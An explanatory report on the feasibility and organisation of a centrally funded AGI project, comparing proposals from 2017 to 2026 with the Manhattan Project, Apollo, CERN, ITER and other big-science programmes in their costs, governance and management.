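# A Large, Centrally Funded AGI Project: Feasibility and Organisation

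## What would a centrally funded AGI project be, and who has proposed one?

A centrally funded AGI project is a public programme in which one or more governments would pay for and direct the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. Private companies build the most capable AI systems today, but since about 2017, researchers, think tanks and an advisory body of the US Congress have argued that states should take on the task themselves. They usually compare their proposals to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon, or CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

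### AGI and frontier models

Proponents define AGI differently, and the definition determines when the project could stop. *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, uses a very demanding one. The Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the national-security side of trade with China, describes systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different standards, because a system could match a competent professional in every field and still fall well short of the best living mathematician.

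The economist Samuel Hammond used a much lower threshold for AGI in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). It came from the forecasting site Metaculus, which defines "weak" AGI as a single system that can compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks. Forecasters there expected weak AGI in 2026 and a "strong" version, including robotic abilities, about five years later. A project aiming for the weak threshold might have little left to do by now, while one aiming for the Commission's could continue for years after most people agreed that AGI had arrived.

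Chinese policy documents use the term 通用人工智能, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the Commission, that the Chinese term refers to broadly capable AI and does not equate it with human intelligence. A claim that China has an "AGI programme" may therefore mean much less than it seems to.

Wherever the bar for AGI is set, the project would have to build frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Such a model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers gather text, images and other data, then process it in parallel on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. A language model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its weights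 slightly to reduce the error. This computation, called a training run, often lasts months and produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further so that it follows instructions, works through problems in steps and refuses some requests. The finished weights are a computer file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For 2025, Luong lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest American run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the largest Chinese one, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, or about a thirtieth as much. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need roughly 16,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run. A hundred thousand such chips would need 58 days if they all ran at full speed without a pause. In practice, chips spend much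 of their time waiting for data, and engineers have to design the run to continue when chips fail, because with so many running at once some always do.

Companies do nearly all of this work. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta; Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. Most Chinese developers publish their weights. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs secret, and Luong notes that they also guard their training know-how, infrastructure design and the make-up of their data as trade secrets. A new government laboratory could therefore learn a lot from published Chinese work, but to get the full American methods it would have to hire people who know them, contract with their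 employers, or rediscover them.

### Two kinds of big science

A big-science programme is research organised around one goal or facility and so costly that governments fund it centrally. The AGI proposals draw on two kinds of big-science programme.

In a moonshot-style programme, such as the Manhattan Project or Apollo, a state sets one defined goal and a deadline, and directs the work until it reaches the goal. In a collider-style programme, many states share the cost of a facility over decades, and scientists from all of them use it, with no single goal or deadline that would end the programme. The standard example is CERN and its Large Hadron Collider, where physicists smash protons together. A moonshot that misses its goal has failed, however much people learned along the way, whereas a collider may still be a success after ten years without a new discovery.

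AGI is a goal, like a Moon landing, but the project's most expensive asset would be a set of data centres, which many groups could share as physicists share a collider. Proponents can therefore compare the project to either CERN or the Manhattan Project, though neither fits exactly. Their choice probably reflects their politics as much as the engineering, since "CERN" suggests open science among friendly states and "Manhattan Project" suggests secrecy and an enemy.

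### The proposals, from 2017 to 2026

The first calls came from people who thought AI was moving too slowly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, argued in the New York Times in 2017 that the field was stuck, that university laboratories were too small to solve the problem and that companies had other priorities. He called for an international laboratory modelled on CERN. A year later, the European researchers who founded the CLAIRE network asked for a central European hub, also modelled on CERN, partly to keep talent from leaving.

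By 2023 the worry had reversed. OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Hammond wrote because he thought AGI was coming soon and normal government channels were too slow to deal with it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his essay series *Situational Awareness* and forecast that the US government would end up running its own AGI project, whether or not it planned to at the time.

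The proposal with the most official standing came that November from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The recommendation is a paragraph long, with two bullet points on long-term contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies. It does not specify a budget, a date or who would be in charge.

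It is unclear whether the Commission still supports the AGI programme. A year later, its *2025 Report to Congress* made 28 recommendations and singled out ten as the most important. Nine of those ten are public, and none repeats the AGI programme. The closest to a moonshot is a "Quantum First" goal for quantum computing by 2030. The tenth is in a classified annex, and the Commission discloses only that it concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", which could describe an AGI programme or many other things.

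The Commission issued its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026, with a chapter on China's effort to control the whole chain of AI production from chips to model weights. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, the new AI recommendations include independent security assessments for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that their sales do not crowd out American needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme, but it is a short news item covering 30 recommendations and may leave things out, so the omission is weaker evidence than the 2025 list. The most likely reading is that the Commission now gives the idea less public priority but has not renounced it.

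The case for a race has also been challenged. Chan told the House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, science and government. Luong, writing for the Commission itself, describes a Chinese strategy built on wide adoption and steady improvement rather than a single breakthrough model. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or turned to it because it lacks chips. If the shortage is the reason, Beijing might change course once it has more chips. Still, anyone who justifies an American project by pointing to a Chinese one needs better evidence than the 2024 recommendation supplied.

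European proponents have a different complaint, that Europe has no leading developer. The most developed European plan of 2025 is *CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Centre wants the European Union to build its own frontier models through an institution whose core mission is trustworthy AI. In 2025 and 2026, attention also turned to projects that several governments would run together. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a series on what an international AGI project might look like. One of its designs borrows from Intelsat, through which states jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s, and so treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science experiment.

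### Three different projects with the same name

The terms "CERN for AI" and "Manhattan Project for AI" each have at least three meanings, and people who argue about them often have different meanings in mind.

Some people take a centrally funded AGI project to mean a pool of computers. The state buys chips and shares them among universities and small firms, which cannot afford the chips that large companies have. The US National AI Research Resource is an existing example. Others mean a laboratory that trains frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations proposes one, and the Commission's recommendation would require someone, possibly a contractor, to run one. A third group means a project only for safety research, which would study how advanced models go wrong and how to control them.

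*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats a joint AI megaproject and a wider distribution of compute as separate options for governments. The arithmetic above supports this distinction. Suppose a government buys the hundred thousand chips that could, at full speed, carry out a run the size of Grok 4's in 58 days. If it divides them equally among a thousand research teams, each team gets a hundred chips and can manage a run one-thousandth as large in the same time. That could be an excellent use of public money, but it would not produce a frontier model, and its success would not be evidence that a government can build one.

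The line between safety research and frontier development is harder to hold, as Hammond's essay shows. He gives his project five functions:

1. It would bring together the heads of the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols.
2. It would build government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks.
3. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models inside secure facilities.
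4. It would give academics and other outsiders large models to examine.
5. It would provide a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own use.

The fourth and fifth functions resemble a pool of computers. The second and third lead to a frontier laboratory, because Hammond also sorts research into three tiers of risk and reserves the largest training runs for the government's own secure sites. He wants the state to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some it has reason to think are dangerous, because he sees no other way to learn what such models can do years before private companies build them.

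He concedes that acting on this reasoning risks creating what he fears. Whether or not one accepts the reasoning, a "safety project" of this kind has to be able to train the most powerful models in the world, and it faces nearly all the practical difficulties of a project that pursues AGI for its own sake. A safety institute that only tested other people's models would face far fewer. The plans covered here are therefore those that include training frontier models, whatever their titles.

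### What "feasible" means

People who disagree about whether such a project could work often have different obstacles in mind. There are four, and any one of them could make the project fail.

A large budget can speed up the development of AGI only if somebody knows roughly how to build it. More money would help if today's methods can reach AGI with more compute and better engineering, but if an unknown idea is missing, a government could spend a great deal on the wrong approach.

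A government would need money, chips and power for a centrally funded AGI project, and each is a separate constraint. A parliament can approve funding quickly, but the factories that make advanced chips already have other customers, and a power station takes years to build.

A centrally funded AGI project might be too hard to organise, because thousands of capable people with ample funds can still get in each other's way. How badly they do so depends on how far they can divide the problem into parts, and frontier AI may be harder or easier to divide than a rocket.

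**Will governments agree to the project and keep paying for it?** They would have to agree on who controls the result, and keep to that agreement through elections and changes of priority. Each additional member state brings money and perhaps chips, which helps with the other questions, but it can also block decisions or leave. Even a single government may lose interest. The Commission made an AGI programme its first recommendation in November 2024, but the programme was missing from the priorities it published twelve months later.

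## How did the Manhattan Project and Apollo succeed, and does AI development resemble them?

The Manhattan Project produced atomic bombs within three years of the US Army taking charge, and Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after Congress agreed to fund it. Both had a technical route that worked, enough materials, an organisation that held together and a government that kept paying. Some of this came from good management, which another government could copy, but the rest came from circumstances that an AGI project may not share.

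### Size and cost

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Cost in recent money | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | $309 billion (2025 dollars) |
| Peak yearly share of US GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 | about 400,000 |

The Manhattan Project's costs come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), which also put Apollo's cost at $19.4 billion. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* (2019) gives a total of $25.8 billion, including launch sites, other facilities and overheads. Dreier went back to NASA's budget submissions and found large gaps in the table behind the lower figure. For example, the table shows no spending on the Saturn I rocket before 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961.

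Converting these sums into today's money is imprecise. The Congressional Research Service valued Apollo at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, while The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Inflation since 2008 and The Planetary Society's wider count of costs explain part of the gap. The rest comes from its use of NASA's own price index, which tracks the cost of aerospace labour and materials.

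Spending as a share of GDP is a better guide to how hard a country was trying. Sources put Apollo's peak at either 0.4% or 0.8% of GDP, depending on whether they count only Apollo or all of NASA. In fiscal year 1966, Apollo received about $3.0 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, while NASA as a whole spent about $5.9 billion, or nearly 0.8%. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA's total for that year as $4.5 billion, which would be about 0.6%, but Dreier points out that this series covers only research and development, not construction or administration.

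The share given for the Manhattan Project, about 0.4% of GDP, is right, but the Congressional Research Service wrongly names 1946 as the peak year. Monthly figures from the official history add up to $939 million in 1944, when GDP was roughly $220 billion, and only $281 million in 1946. The same share of today's US GDP, which is about $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion, but only in the peak year.

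*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to show that 125,310 people worked on the project in June 1944. About half a million had worked on it by August 1945, because 17 to 20% of construction workers at the two largest sites quit or lost their jobs each month. Apollo's workforce is usually estimated at about 400,000 people at its peak, most of them employed by contractors.

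Very few of the Manhattan Project's workers were scientists designing a bomb. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80% of the money went on plants to make the bomb's fuel and only 4% on Los Alamos, the design laboratory. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Frontier AI is similar in that a fairly small number of researchers depend on extremely expensive industrial facilities.

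### How Groves ran the Manhattan Project

Making the fuel was the hardest part. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers had to separate the two using their tiny difference in weight. The alternative was to turn uranium-238 into plutonium in a nuclear reactor and extract the plutonium chemically.

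In the summer of 1942 nobody had authority over the whole Manhattan Project. A civilian science office ran the research while the Army prepared to build the plants, and the Army's first director put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's official history, recounts that within two days Groves had moved to acquire the site and secured a higher priority rating for scarce materials. The rating mattered a great deal in wartime, when copper for magnet coils ran so short that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead.

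In May 1942 the scientific leaders had four ways of making fuel and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. Groves thought that time was worth more than money and that a wrong decision was better than none. In October he gave the reactor scientists in Chicago a week to settle on a design. In November his committee dropped one of the four methods, the centrifuge, and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three without building pilot plants first.

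Skipping the pilot plants led to faults and delays. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and dirt in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves shut down the first production unit in December 1943, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. By then he had realised that no single uranium process would deliver enough fuel in time. He added another, which the Navy had been developing separately, and planned to feed the partly enriched output of some plants into others. The uranium routes turned out to work best in combination, although funding several had seemed like insurance against picking the wrong one.

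Industrial companies built and ran the plants. Groves recruited the chemical company DuPont for the plutonium work by appealing to its patriotism. DuPont, which still resented accusations of profiteering in the First World War, charged its costs plus one dollar, gave the government all the patents and promised to leave the bomb business when the war ended.

The Manhattan Project separated its workers into compartments to maintain secrecy, and many learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. Los Alamos, the project's best-known research site, was a partial exception. Oppenheimer proposed a laboratory closed to the outside where scientists could talk freely among themselves, and Groves agreed. The laboratory's founders thought open discussion would speed up the research.

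Gosling argues that secrecy helped Groves by letting him make decisions without the usual politics. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque without knowing what it was for. Wellerstein is much more critical of secrecy in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. Secrecy hid the rising cost, which reached five times the $400 million first guessed by the government's chief science adviser. It also hid a change of purpose, from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan, and it did not keep out Soviet spies.

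### How NASA ran Apollo

NASA worked in public and asked Congress for money every year. In 1962 it chose to reach the Moon by sending a small lander down from a mother ship in lunar orbit, and it did not develop the alternatives in parallel.

With thousands of contractors, NASA risked ending up with parts that did not fit together. It dealt with this through what it called systems management. A central programme office kept the master specification for the rocket and spacecraft. A contractor that wanted to change a part had to show how the change would affect weight, cost, schedule and neighbouring parts, and the office approved or refused it.

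NASA tested Apollo in stages, each adding something new. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA redesigned the capsule. The agency flew the complete Saturn V rocket without a crew that November and sent a crew into Earth orbit in October 1968. Astronauts circled the Moon that December, tested the lander in Earth orbit in March 1969, and in May rehearsed everything except the landing. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July.

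NASA's cost forecast was more accurate than the Army's, perhaps because NASA's head, James Webb, expected things to go wrong. According to a biography by Piers Bizony quoted in *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, Webb's staff estimated $10 billion and then $13 billion, but he told Congress that Apollo would cost more than $20 billion. The anecdote is second-hand, but the figure he gave Congress was quite close to the final cost.

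Apollo's budget fell well before the first landing. In Dreier's reconstruction, it was $3.38 billion in the 1967 fiscal year, $3.01 billion in 1968 and $2.45 billion in 1969. Fiscal years then ended on 30 June, so Apollo 11 landed in the 1970 fiscal year, when the budget was $1.93 billion, 43% below the 1967 peak. Much of this fall came from NASA finishing its main construction work and spending less on the Saturn rockets, which took $1.54 billion in 1966 but only $0.58 billion in 1969. The Planetary Society argues that Apollo kept to its schedule because it had the money early, when the engineers still had hard problems to solve.

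An AGI project might not follow the same spending curve. If each new model needs a larger training run than the last, spending could be highest at the end, when a government that has already paid for years is most likely to lose patience.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal research on energy technology after the oil crisis of 1973, which observers generally consider less successful. Energy research cost more in total than either project, at $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years. But the bomb and the Moon landing each had one goal and one customer, the government that was paying. Energy research was supposed to diversify the country's energy sources, produce things that would sell and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Its final customers were in the private sector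 and could decline to buy.

The comparison with energy research is suggestive rather than conclusive, because a shortage of money may explain some of the difference. Energy research never received more than 0.1% of GDP in a year, a quarter of what the Manhattan Project and Apollo reached. Still, a clear goal and a single customer are two of the four conditions that would help an AGI project. The other two are basic science that is settled enough to build on and the absence of a private industry already pursuing the same goal.

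Everyone could see when the Manhattan Project and Apollo had met their goals. The test bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and the Apollo 11 crew returned from the Moon. AGI has no equivalent moment, because its definitions range from matching a typical college graduate to surpassing the best human minds. A government could choose a set of tests in advance and declare success when a model passed them. But the project's staff would then aim for the tests, and a model might pass them all and still be disappointing at real work. AI development compares poorly with both projects in this respect, though choosing the tests carefully would help.

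Gosling's history shows that much of the bomb's physics was still unsettled when engineering began, although people often assume otherwise. In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that a bomb would need between two and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The estimates doubled during 1942, and in July 1943 Los Alamos warned that it would need three times more fuel than expected. On 1 December 1942, Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

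The physicists did have a theory from which they could work out which quantities they still needed to measure, and how. Apollo's engineers were better off still, since the laws of motion that govern a flight to the Moon had been known for centuries. AI developers can predict fairly well how much a bigger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but they have no theory of how small those errors must be before the model counts as AGI. A government could start before everything is known, as Groves did, but it would have much less idea of how much work remained.

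**A single customer.** Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports the view of American and British researchers that neither programme needed large numbers of people and firms to adopt its technology. AI, by contrast, is useful to almost everyone, and this has led to an argument that governments need not own it. Private companies already supply nearly all the electricity, steel and computers that armies depend on. Building a bomber takes electricity at every stage, but the government does not have to keep power stations secret, because a rival with plenty of electricity still lacks the blueprints and the engineers. On this view AI is also a general input, which the state can buy like any other customer. The state can then add its own secret data and tools, and protect only those final steps. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state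 controlled almost the whole chain from ore to bomb.

The best reply is that the expensive step in AI is training the model, and adapting a finished model to a particular job can be quick and cheap, whereas the last steps in building a bomber are hard to copy. That makes the training run look more like uranium enrichment than like a power station. Stealing model weights would also be worse than stealing bomb designs, because the thief would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. Soviet spies got deep inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own fuel plants, employed an estimated 600,000 people on its bomb and did not test one until 1949.

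This is a good reason for a government to guard the most capable models, perhaps very closely. It is a weaker reason for the government to build them, since it already sets security rules for private companies that make weapons. The input argument also becomes weaker as models improve, because if a general model can do military work with hardly any adaptation, there are no secret final steps left to protect.

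**Neither project had private rivals.** In 1942 no company was trying to build an atomic bomb, and in 1961 none was trying to reach the Moon, so Groves and NASA could hire companies without competing against them. In a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic in October 2026, the economic historian Adam Tooze sees this as the real difference from AI. In his account, the Manhattan Project was the model of industrial policy run by state experts, whereas private companies developed AI from the technology behind search engines and advertising. They first paid for it from their own cash and have since turned to Wall Street. He says AI's leading figures are business people with enormous conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe, others suspect them of wanting rules that would protect their position.

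Governments have taken over privately funded science before. Private foundations paid for most American work on uranium in 1939 and 1940, and the first federal contribution, in February 1940, was $6,000. Less than three years later the Army was in charge. But the foundations had no investors to compensate and no product on sale, and many of the physicists wanted the government to take a larger role. An AI project would have to outbid companies for researchers and chips, hire those companies as contractors, or take them over. Of the four conditions, AI most plainly fails this one, and good management would not restore it.

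### Which analogy, if any?

Some people accept a national programme and object only to using the Manhattan Project as its model. The US-China Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. Chessen and Martell (2025) reply in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare) that Apollo would be a better model. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so they are not hostile to national-security arguments.

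Their main concern is that nuclear power suffered for decades from its association with the bomb, and that the public would be just as suspicious of AI from a secret military programme. They also doubt that AGI will be a "wonder weapon" that wins a contest simply by existing. They expect the advantage to go to the country that uses AI most widely and well, and warn that a race to build data centres and power stations would suit China, which is very good at building both. Their Apollo-style programme would therefore spread AI through the economy, develop civilian uses, fund neglected research approaches, work on safety and security, build a national data infrastructure, expand the energy supply and conduct diplomacy with China.

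Apollo was much narrower than the programme Chessen and Martell propose. It had one overriding goal, and the scholarships and spin-off technologies they admire were by-products. A programme with seven aims, several of which depend on private firms and the public adopting AI, looks more like the energy research that the Congressional Research Service contrasted with Apollo. Openness is also harder for AI than it was for NASA. NASA could show the landing to hundreds of millions of television viewers without teaching them how to repeat it, but anyone with enough chips can run a model once its weights are public. Chessen and Martell want to protect expensive models from theft, so even their programme would have to keep some of its core work secret.

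The argument about accountability is stronger. NASA had to justify Apollo's budget to Congress every year and still met its deadline, which suggests that a large technical programme can succeed without the freedom from scrutiny that Groves had.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published by War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) objects to nuclear analogies more broadly. She argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons dominates the AI debate and is misdirecting policy. A US president can order a nuclear launch that kills multitudes within half an hour, whereas when the head of an AI company releases a model, the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons does find the comparison helpful in one way, as a warning against leaving such grave decisions to single individuals.

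Her objection applies mainly to AI as a weapon. Someone can agree that a model is nothing like a bomb and still want to know how Groves got plants built so fast. But her point about individuals also matters for a state-run project, which would take decisions away from company executives. If it followed the Manhattan Project closely, it would give those decisions to a very small group of officials. Wellerstein notes that fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy on the bomb.

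Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only in the face of a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. Some supporters of an AGI project believe they face such a threat from a rival state that could build AGI first. The history of the Manhattan Project is a reason to check how close the rival is, because Germany never started a serious production programme, and according to Gosling it was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies did not establish this until an intelligence mission in 1944, when the Manhattan Project was already at its peak.

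## How do CERN and other shared science facilities work, and what would carry over to AI?

CERN answers to 25 governments and has operated for more than seventy years without a deadline, whereas the Manhattan Project and Apollo each answered to one government. A new organisation modelled on CERN would have to copy its voting rules, budget and division of labour, but people who want a "CERN for AI" tend to focus more on its reputation for open, peaceful science.

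### How 25 governments share control

CERN builds and runs accelerators, machines that drive particles to nearly the speed of light so that physicists can smash them together and study the debris. After the Second World War, no European country could keep up with American physics on its own, and many of Europe's best scientists were leaving. Twelve states approved a founding treaty in July 1953, about a year and a half after their first conference on the subject. The treaty took effect in September 1954.

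CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971) limits the organisation to basic research, rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council, the governing body, and has one vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Two-thirds of all members must approve a new research programme or the choice of Director-General, and a new member can join only if every existing one agrees. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

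If every state had one vote and only the number of votes mattered, small states could spend the money of large states that pay a hundred times more. CERN bases contributions on each member's net national income, averaged over three years. For 2026, CERN set the total at 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany owes 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0%, Italy 9.6% and Estonia less than 0.2%.

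Under the rules of CERN's Finance Committee, which includes all member states and advises the Council, a budget needs the support of two-thirds of the states that vote (CERN, 2022). The supporting states must also account for at least 70% of the contributions of the states present and 51% of all contributions. This second requirement is a form of weighted voting, because each state's vote counts in proportion to its contribution.

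If all 25 members voted, Germany and the United Kingdom could together block a budget, because they pay 35.5% of the 2026 contributions. The nine smallest contributors could also block it, although they pay less than 6% between them, because the other sixteen states make up just under two-thirds of the members. The committee tries to reach consensus before voting, which is sensible because a minority of states can block a budget.

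The treaty also requires a state that joins after construction to pay towards what the others have already built, and CERN uses the money to reduce the other members' contributions. A state that gives notice to leave remains a member until the end of the following financial year. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983.

CERN's members nearly always pay their contributions. According to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), they had left only 0.1% of that year's contributions unpaid. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an associate member, CERN waived half of Ukraine's contribution for 2022 and all of it for the next three years, and the full members made up the difference in proportion to their shares.

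Member states track what they get back from CERN. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines a "return coefficient" as a country's share of CERN's supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. Anything below 1 counts as poorly balanced, and in 2025 only ten countries were balanced. Importantly, though, CERN collects most of its income as cash and chooses its own suppliers.

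### Who runs the accelerator and who does the science

The people who make discoveries at CERN are mostly visiting scientists employed by universities and laboratories elsewhere. In 2025 CERN had 12,639 of these visitors, known as users, and the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff. Running its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), took 294 staff and 125 million francs, about a tenth of what the members pay. At the end of 2024, 2,101 users were at American institutes, more than in any member state (CERN, 2025), although the United States is only an observer and has no vote.

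The accelerator and the experiments have separate budgets. Wells explains in *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments* (2024) that since the 1980s CERN's members have paid for the accelerators, while the participating institutes have built the detectors that record the collisions. The institutes' contributions are mostly in kind, meaning they supply equipment and work instead of money.

An experiment begins when physicists form a provisional group and propose a detector. Independent experts review the proposal in stages, up to a full technical design. A board under the Director-General then weighs their advice against the money and support available, and the Council makes the final decision when it approves CERN's medium-term plan. Four groups proposed general-purpose detectors for the LHC. Two merged in 1992 to form ATLAS, which CERN accepted along with a third proposal, CMS. It rejected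 the fourth.

ATLAS is a 7,000-tonne particle detector at CERN. ATLAS's *The Collaboration* lists more than 5,500 members from over 170 institutions in 40 countries, who elect their leader through a board every two years. They have no single employer, and little formally binds such a group together. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation of the CMS Detector* (2002), which covers another detector at CERN, is explicitly not legally binding. Under it, institutes must help run and maintain the components they supplied, and they split common costs according to how many of their PhD-level scientists may sign the collaboration's papers. A funding agency can withdraw with eighteen months' notice and negotiated compensation. If the funders fail to agree on next year's costs, the last agreed arrangement continues.

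This probably works because everyone wants the same reward: the data and a place on the author list. Physicists get both by contributing, and would struggle to get either anywhere else. An institute that broke its promises would also let down the people it hoped to work with for the next twenty years.

### The Large Hadron Collider's costs and delays

The LHC took a long time to approve, even though CERN already had a 27-kilometre tunnel to put it in. In June 1994 nearly all the members were ready to vote for it, but Germany and the United Kingdom held out until France and Switzerland, the host countries, agreed to pay extra. The Council approved the collider that December, to be built in two stages because money was short. Japan, the United States and other non-members then offered contributions, which let CERN plan for a single stage. In 1996 Germany, which was still paying for reunification,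 pressed for cuts to CERN's budget. The Council agreed, but that December it still approved the full machine for 2005 and let CERN borrow to cover the gap.

The estimate for the accelerator was 2.6 billion francs, excluding CERN's own staff, with very little room for error. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost another 480 million francs and CERN's share of the experiments another 50 million. The superconducting magnets that steer the beam accounted for a large part of the increase. CERN cut other research, took out a loan from the European Investment Bank and moved the completion date to 2007.

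The first beam went round CERN's Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed, liquid helium burst out, and repairs took more than a year. Physicists began their main programme of collisions in March 2010 and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle they had most wanted to find, in July 2012.

The accelerator cost about 4.6 billion francs, including roughly 0.9 billion for staff. Excluding staff, and without adjusting for inflation, it cost about 40% more than the 1996 estimate. CERN spent about 6 billion francs in total, including its share of the detectors, the computing and the work on older accelerators. The result is respectable for a new kind of machine, but CERN had a big head start because it already had the tunnel, the staff and a chain of smaller accelerators to feed the new one.

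### Three other big-science programmes

| | Planned cost | Final or latest cost | Planned duration | Actual duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider (accelerator) | 2.6 billion francs, without staff | 4.6 billion francs, with staff | 9 years (1996–2005) | 12 years (1996–2008) |
| ITER | about €5 billion | more than €20 billion | 10 years (2006–2016) | at least 28 years (2006–2034) |
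| Superconducting Super Collider | $4.4 billion | more than $11 billion forecast, about $2 billion spent | 9 years (1987–1996) | cancelled after 6 years (1993) |
| Human Genome Project | about $3 billion | $2.7 billion | 15 years (1990–2005) | 12½ years (1990–2003) |

**ITER** is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release far more energy than it takes to heat them. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. Europe covers about 45% of the cost and the others about 9% each, and roughly nine-tenths of the contributions are made in kind rather than in cash.

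Governments like in-kind contributions because the money stays at home and their own companies learn to make the parts. ITER relied on such contributions, so several countries made pieces of the same component under contracts that the central organisation did not control. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the centre of the reactor, comes in nine sections from South Korea and Europe. When engineers examined the first sections on site, they found the edges too misshapen to weld as planned, and the repairs delayed assembly.

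In 2024, ITER's managers announced a revised schedule, which they estimated would add €5 billion to the cost. Research would start in 2034, and operation with the fuel mixture that produces most of the energy would start in 2039. The full cost is hard to establish, because each member pays for its parts at its own prices and need not publish what it spent. In 2018 a US Energy Department official put the total at $65 billion, about three times ITER's own figure at the time, and ITER disputed it. Members could not withdraw during the first ten years, and any member that withdraws must still pay its share of the construction cost. These rules have kept ITER going through delays that might have ended a national project.

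**The Superconducting Super Collider** was a US national project, which President Reagan approved in 1987. It was to have an 87-kilometre ring under the Texas countryside and almost three times the LHC's planned energy. The cost estimate rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, partly because engineers decided the magnets needed a wider opening for the beam. The US government hoped for large foreign contributions, but it asked for them after choosing the site and design, and got very little. Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and about 23 kilometres of tunnel dug.

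A treaty might have prolonged the American Super Collider without making it any better managed, as ITER's history suggests. The LHC survived its own cost crisis eight years after the Super Collider was cancelled, and a government that wanted to cancel the LHC would have had to persuade others or leave CERN. But the LHC's overrun was much smaller in proportion, and the Super Collider needed a new tunnel and a new laboratory, so the LHC's survival doesn't show that a treaty would have saved the Super Collider.

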